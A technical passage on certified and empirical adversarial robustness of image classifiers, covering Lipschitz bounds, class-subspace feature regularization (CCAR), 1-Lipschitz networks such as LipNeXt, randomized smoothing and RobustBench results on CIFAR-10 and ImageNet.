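The participation ratio only reflects how evenly the samples are spread across directions, so it can be low even for a region that contains balls. For example, if natural images of one class have a ratio of 10, adding every perturbation of length up to 0.5 makes the set full-dimensional. But the perturbations add at most 0.25 to a total variance of around 190, so the ratio stays close to 10.

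The ratio also depends on how one samples. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because a finite sample slightly underestimates the true value of 3,072. The standard network's ratio is almost the same, at 3,060. Its samples start as noise and barely change before the network becomes confident, so their ratio mostly reflects the starting noise. Consistent with this, CLIP's samples for a string of random letters had about the same ratio as those for "a photo of a bedroom". If we instead sampled the standard network's region by collecting the test images that it confidently labels "cat", the ratio would be close to 10.

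The correlation with robustness is still informative. In fragile networks, a confident region for every class lies a short distance from almost any noise image. Salvatore and colleagues found that in more robust networks, the search has to change the image much more. The changes also concentrate in fewer directions. The distances were similar but slightly smaller when the search started from natural images of other classes, as an attack typically would.

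The confidence threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on CIFAR-10 test images, whereas robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the images they classify correctly. For a robust network, the region above 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary images of the class, which is partly why it is harder to reach from noise. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer.

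## Carrying a guarantee from features back to pixels

An encoder can bring the features of photographs close to class subspaces, but attackers change pixels. A guarantee about features extends to pixels only if the encoder can't turn a small change in the image into a large change in its features. Ordinary encoders greatly amplify small changes, and training for subspace structure doesn't by itself prevent this. The most robust classifiers available control this amplification or train against it directly, and they don't use class subspaces.

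### Dividing by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every feature vector within a distance $r$ of $h(x)$, where $h$ is the encoder and $x$ the image. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{r}{L}.$$

For features of length 1 on orthogonal class subspaces, a nearest-subspace classifier has $r\approx0.7$. With $L=1$, the guaranteed pixel radius is also 0.7, which is more than the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With $L=100$, it is 0.007, just enough to cover changing one pixel by a single gray level in each of its three color channels.

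The guarantee in pixels depends only on the ratio $r/L$. Multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both $r$ and $L$ by ten, so the guarantee stays the same. For the same reason, $L$ has to include any rescaling of the features. If the raw features of an image have length 0.1, rescaling them to length 1 makes the encoder about ten times as sensitive near that image.

No encoder can guarantee every image a pixel radius larger than half the distance between the closest images from different classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, that distance was 3.61, so the radius is at most 1.8. Orthogonal vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an encoder that maps the classes to orthogonal subspaces needs a Lipschitz constant $L\ge\sqrt2/3.61\approx0.39$. Kirszbraun's theorem implies that some encoder with $L\approx0.39$ puts every image in the sample on the right subspace. But a similar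 encoder exists for randomly labeled noise images, so this one might not work on new images.

The feature guarantee usually covers more than the ball of radius $r/L$. It covers every image whose features lie in the certified set. It is easy to check whether a particular image belongs to this region, but much harder to describe the whole region. The unbounded certified regions that Pal and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 features therefore don't translate into any simple set of pixel changes.

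### Why the constant is large or unknown

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and for a ReLU it is 1. The product is easy to compute but grows quickly. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, which would reduce a radius of 0.7 in feature space to less than a millionth in pixel space.

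The true constant can be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

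Attention layers cause a different problem because they have no finite Lipschitz constant (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). They multiply the input by weights that also depend on the input, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Restricting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 makes the constant finite for a typical transformer, but not necessarily small. The problem affects DINOv2, CRATE and the transformer versions of CLIP. Replacements for attention with a known constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified from its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

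A better upper bound wouldn't help much if the network really is sensitive. Brau and colleagues plot the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary ResNet-56 the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a network whose score vector has constant $L$, the margin can fall at a rate of at most $\sqrt2L$, so this network has

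$$L\ \ge\ \frac{10.2}{0.07\sqrt2}\approx103.$$

A constant of 100 is therefore realistic, at least for a network's scores. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image, although its margin was far smaller.

### Attacks on features

A successful attack also gives a lower bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant $L$. If a perturbation of length $s$ moves an image's features out of a ball of radius $r$ on which the prediction is constant, then $L$ must be at least $r/s$. For $r=0.7$, a successful attack at the usual limit of 0.5 implies that $L$ is at least 1.4, so an encoder doesn't have to be extremely sensitive to fail at that limit.

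An attacker can target the features directly, without reference to any classifier, by changing an image until its feature vector matches that of another image or a caption. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes attacks of this kind on CLIP by Zhao and colleagues. The altered images also misled other large models that process images and text, with a high success rate. If an attacker can match the features of an image from another class, every classifier that uses these features makes the same mistake. The features have then moved the whole distance between the two class subspaces. For orthogonal subspaces and features of length 1, that distance is about 1.4, twice the radius that the nearest-subspace classifier can tolerate.

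CLIP classifies an image by the angle between its features and those of a caption. Salvatore and colleagues report that a photograph typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of 73°) with a simple matching caption such as "an image of a cat," while white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 (76°). Starting from noise, their search found images with a similarity of at least 0.6 (an angle of at most 53°). The features had therefore turned by at least 22°, about seven times the 3° difference between a matching photograph and noise.

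The search did not limit the size of the change, so these figures don't give a value for $L$. They show that images can reach parts of CLIP's feature space far beyond where photographs lie, so we can't infer which features an attacker can produce from a subspace fitted to the features of photographs.

### Class-conditional activation regularization

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, train an encoder to place each class on a subspace chosen in advance. They divide the features into equal blocks, one per class. For an image of class $y$, the features outside that class's block form the forbidden set $O_y$, and the training loss includes the penalty

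$$\frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y}h_j^2.$$

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus three times this penalty. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the remaining 12 are penalized for every class. If the penalty reached zero, the classes would lie on orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces. Unlike rate reduction, the penalty doesn't encourage a class to fill its subspace, so the class's features could still collapse to a single point within that subspace.

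Their certificate covers a perturbation added to the feature vector. If $w_k$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $k$, and each $w_k$ lies in its own class's block, the prediction can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

$$\tau=\min_{k\ne y}\frac{w_y\cdot h}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

This is the distance from the features to the nearest decision boundary. The blocks simplify the formula by making $w_k\cdot h$ zero for every wrong class, but any linear classifier has a certificate of this kind. If the weights and features have length 1 and $h$ points in the direction of $w_y$, the radius is 0.71. If $h$ stays within the correct block but makes an angle of 60° with $w_y$, the radius drops to 0.35. A nearest-subspace classifier would have the same radius in both cases, because it treats all directions within the block alike.

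The proof assumes that clean features lie entirely within the correct block, which would make at least 99% of them zero. Samanta and colleagues found that on average only about 58% were zero for CIFAR-100 and about 28% for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Many features outside the correct block are therefore nonzero, though they may be small, so the simplified certificate doesn't strictly apply. It also gives no radius in pixel space without a bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

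The improvements were clearest when some labels were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features, with some labels randomly changed. The "Contrastive" method trains features to be similar for altered versions of the same image.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Cross-entropy | Contrastive | CCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 52.7% | 72.3% | 74.2% |
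| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 69.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

From the description of the setup, the encoder seems to have been trained and frozen before the linear classifier was fitted to the noisy labels. If so, the results show that the features separate the classes well, but not that the penalty protects an encoder from learning wrong labels.

On ImageNet-100, CCAR was more accurate than ordinary training under random noise and under a single-step gradient attack, with $\ell_\infty$ sizes up to 8/255. Under a 20-step version of the attack, it did about as well as ordinary training. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry doesn't seem to resist multi-step attacks. The tests included neither an attack adapted to the penalty nor AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein designed for reliable evaluation. Stronger attacks could only lower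 the accuracy, so the lack of an advantage after 20 steps already counts against the claim that orthogonal class subspaces alone make a network robust.

### Good geometry on clean images

Ordinary training comes close to an ideal arrangement of features. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes and centered class means of length 1, the means are 1.49 apart, so a nearest-mean classifier tolerates any change of up to 0.75 in the features. Yet the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has an accuracy of 94.8% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Its test features may be less tightly grouped than its training features, but most are close enough to the right mean to be classified correctly. The attack succeeds because it moves them too far.

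The same gap exists for rate reduction. Its objective depends only on where the encoder maps the training images in feature space. The encoder could behave in any way between those images without changing the objective, so its Lipschitz constant could be small or enormous even when the rate reduction is high. A fair test would require perturbing the pixels to attack the encoder and the nearest-subspace classifier together.

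Two earlier defenses that shaped the features did badly under attack. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) pushes the features of each class into a separate region, and *ClusTR* (2020) trains them to form clusters. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, RobustBench lists their accuracy under attack as 0.28% and 0.00%. Both defenses separated the classes in feature space, though without using linear subspaces, and this separation did not make them robust to small changes in the pixels.

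Combining feature geometry with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gives much better results, though the geometry may not be the reason. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) pulls the features of each class towards a preset center. The centers are equally far apart, as in neural collapse. With adversarial training, its network reached 43.5% on RobustBench, while an older adversarially trained network without preset centers reached 44.0%. The older network was larger, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the centers help.

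### Encoders with a controlled constant

One can instead build a network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, which limits the constant of the whole network to 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- add a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, though this only keeps the constant close to 1;
- compute the weights from unrestricted parameters by a formula that always produces an allowed matrix;
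- change the optimizer so that it moves only among orthogonal matrices.

Orthogonal matrices preserve every distance, so in a network built from them, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is much closer to the network's true constant than in an ordinary network. The certified radius follows directly from the margin, as in Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks, so a single run gives both the prediction and the certificate, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs.

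*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to two billion parameters. It uses the third method for the weights and replaces convolutions with shifts. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with wraparound at the edges, and possibly reverses its sign. Rotations and shifts alone can't bring two pictures of cats closer together. LipNeXt does this by taking the absolute value of some of the features, which folds the feature space without stretching it, and by pooling the features at the end.

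The main drawback is lower accuracy. The table gives their results for the best models, with and without extra images made by a diffusion model. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 are the usual 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
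| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

With enough data, LipNeXt comes within a few percentage points of ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it is much further behind on ImageNet. The largest version classifies 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 0.14, and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The ordinary ImageNet models collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) have a median accuracy of 82.6%, and the best reaches 91.0%. LipNeXt's ImageNet results didn't use extra images, and its accuracy was still rising with model size, so part of the gap may close.

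The loss of accuracy makes sense if ordinary networks depend on the low-variance directions that Prach and Lampert studied. An ordinary encoder can magnify small differences along these directions by a factor of 100, whereas an encoder with $L=1$ can't magnify them.

The certificates also depend on the computer's arithmetic. Some methods estimate a layer's largest singular value by an iteration that approaches it from below. Stopping early makes the constant too small and therefore the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a test by Tobler and colleagues that exploited this flaw or similar ones in one certifier. The certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the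 data, so its guarantee depends on how carefully the final network is checked.

### Smoothing the whole pipeline

Randomized smoothing does not require knowing the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Adding the noise to the pixels and taking the vote over the final predictions lets the encoder be part of the base classifier, so the certificate applies to pixels. The smoothing itself provides a Lipschitz bound. If $p$ is the share of noisy copies that vote for a class, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier.

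A subspace classifier could use this method, but its encoder would have to map noisy images to the right subspaces. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a length of about 14, half that of a typical image. Subspaces fitted to the features of clean images may be of little use for images this noisy.

Recent smoothing methods therefore remove the noise before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which is unrelated to the 2024 method with a similar name, varies the noise level $\sigma$ between images. For ImageNet, it removes the noise with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, classifies with a 305-million-parameter transformer, and certifies each image using 10,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy receives the same label, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about $3.2\sigma$.

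Among leading approaches, those that use a diffusion denoiser come closest to using low-dimensional structure, because the denoiser behaves somewhat like a projection onto a small subspace that differs from image to image. But they don't require anyone to specify these subspaces or assign one to each class, and the certificate would remain valid even if the subspaces didn't exist.

### Current robust accuracies

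*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified $\ell_2$ robustness. The table compares LipNeXt's certified accuracies with RobustBench's top results against attacks. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Type of result |
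|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | attacks |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | certified |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | certified |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | certified |

The certified figure for CIFAR-10 is more than 30 points below the attack figure, even though it covers smaller perturbations. Some of this difference must come from images on which LipNeXt is robust but not certified to be, and some from the attacks failing to find perturbations that would succeed. The two networks also differ in their actual robustness.

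LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 is the best for a Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, but Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% at that radius with smoothing in 2019. Neither result is of much use for the $\ell_\infty$ limits, because a change of 4/255 to every value of a full-size ImageNet photograph has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1.

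The second and third results in the table are probably too high. Both come from MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its features from their mean. Bunzel also lists MeanSparse as the leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 75.3%, but stronger attacks recorded on RobustBench reduced this to 73.1%, below the original network's 73.7%. In another CIFAR-10 case, the modified network fell to 68.9%, compared with 71.1% for the original. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench figures are 42.3% for the modified network and 42.7% for the original. In all three cases, the modified network was slightly less robust than the original against the strongest attacks tried.

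Adversarial training therefore accounts for nearly all the empirical robustness. The 73.7% network used 300 million synthetic images. According to Brau and colleagues, the network's developers estimated that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times the computation already used. None of the networks in the table places classes on separate subspaces, in either pixels or features.
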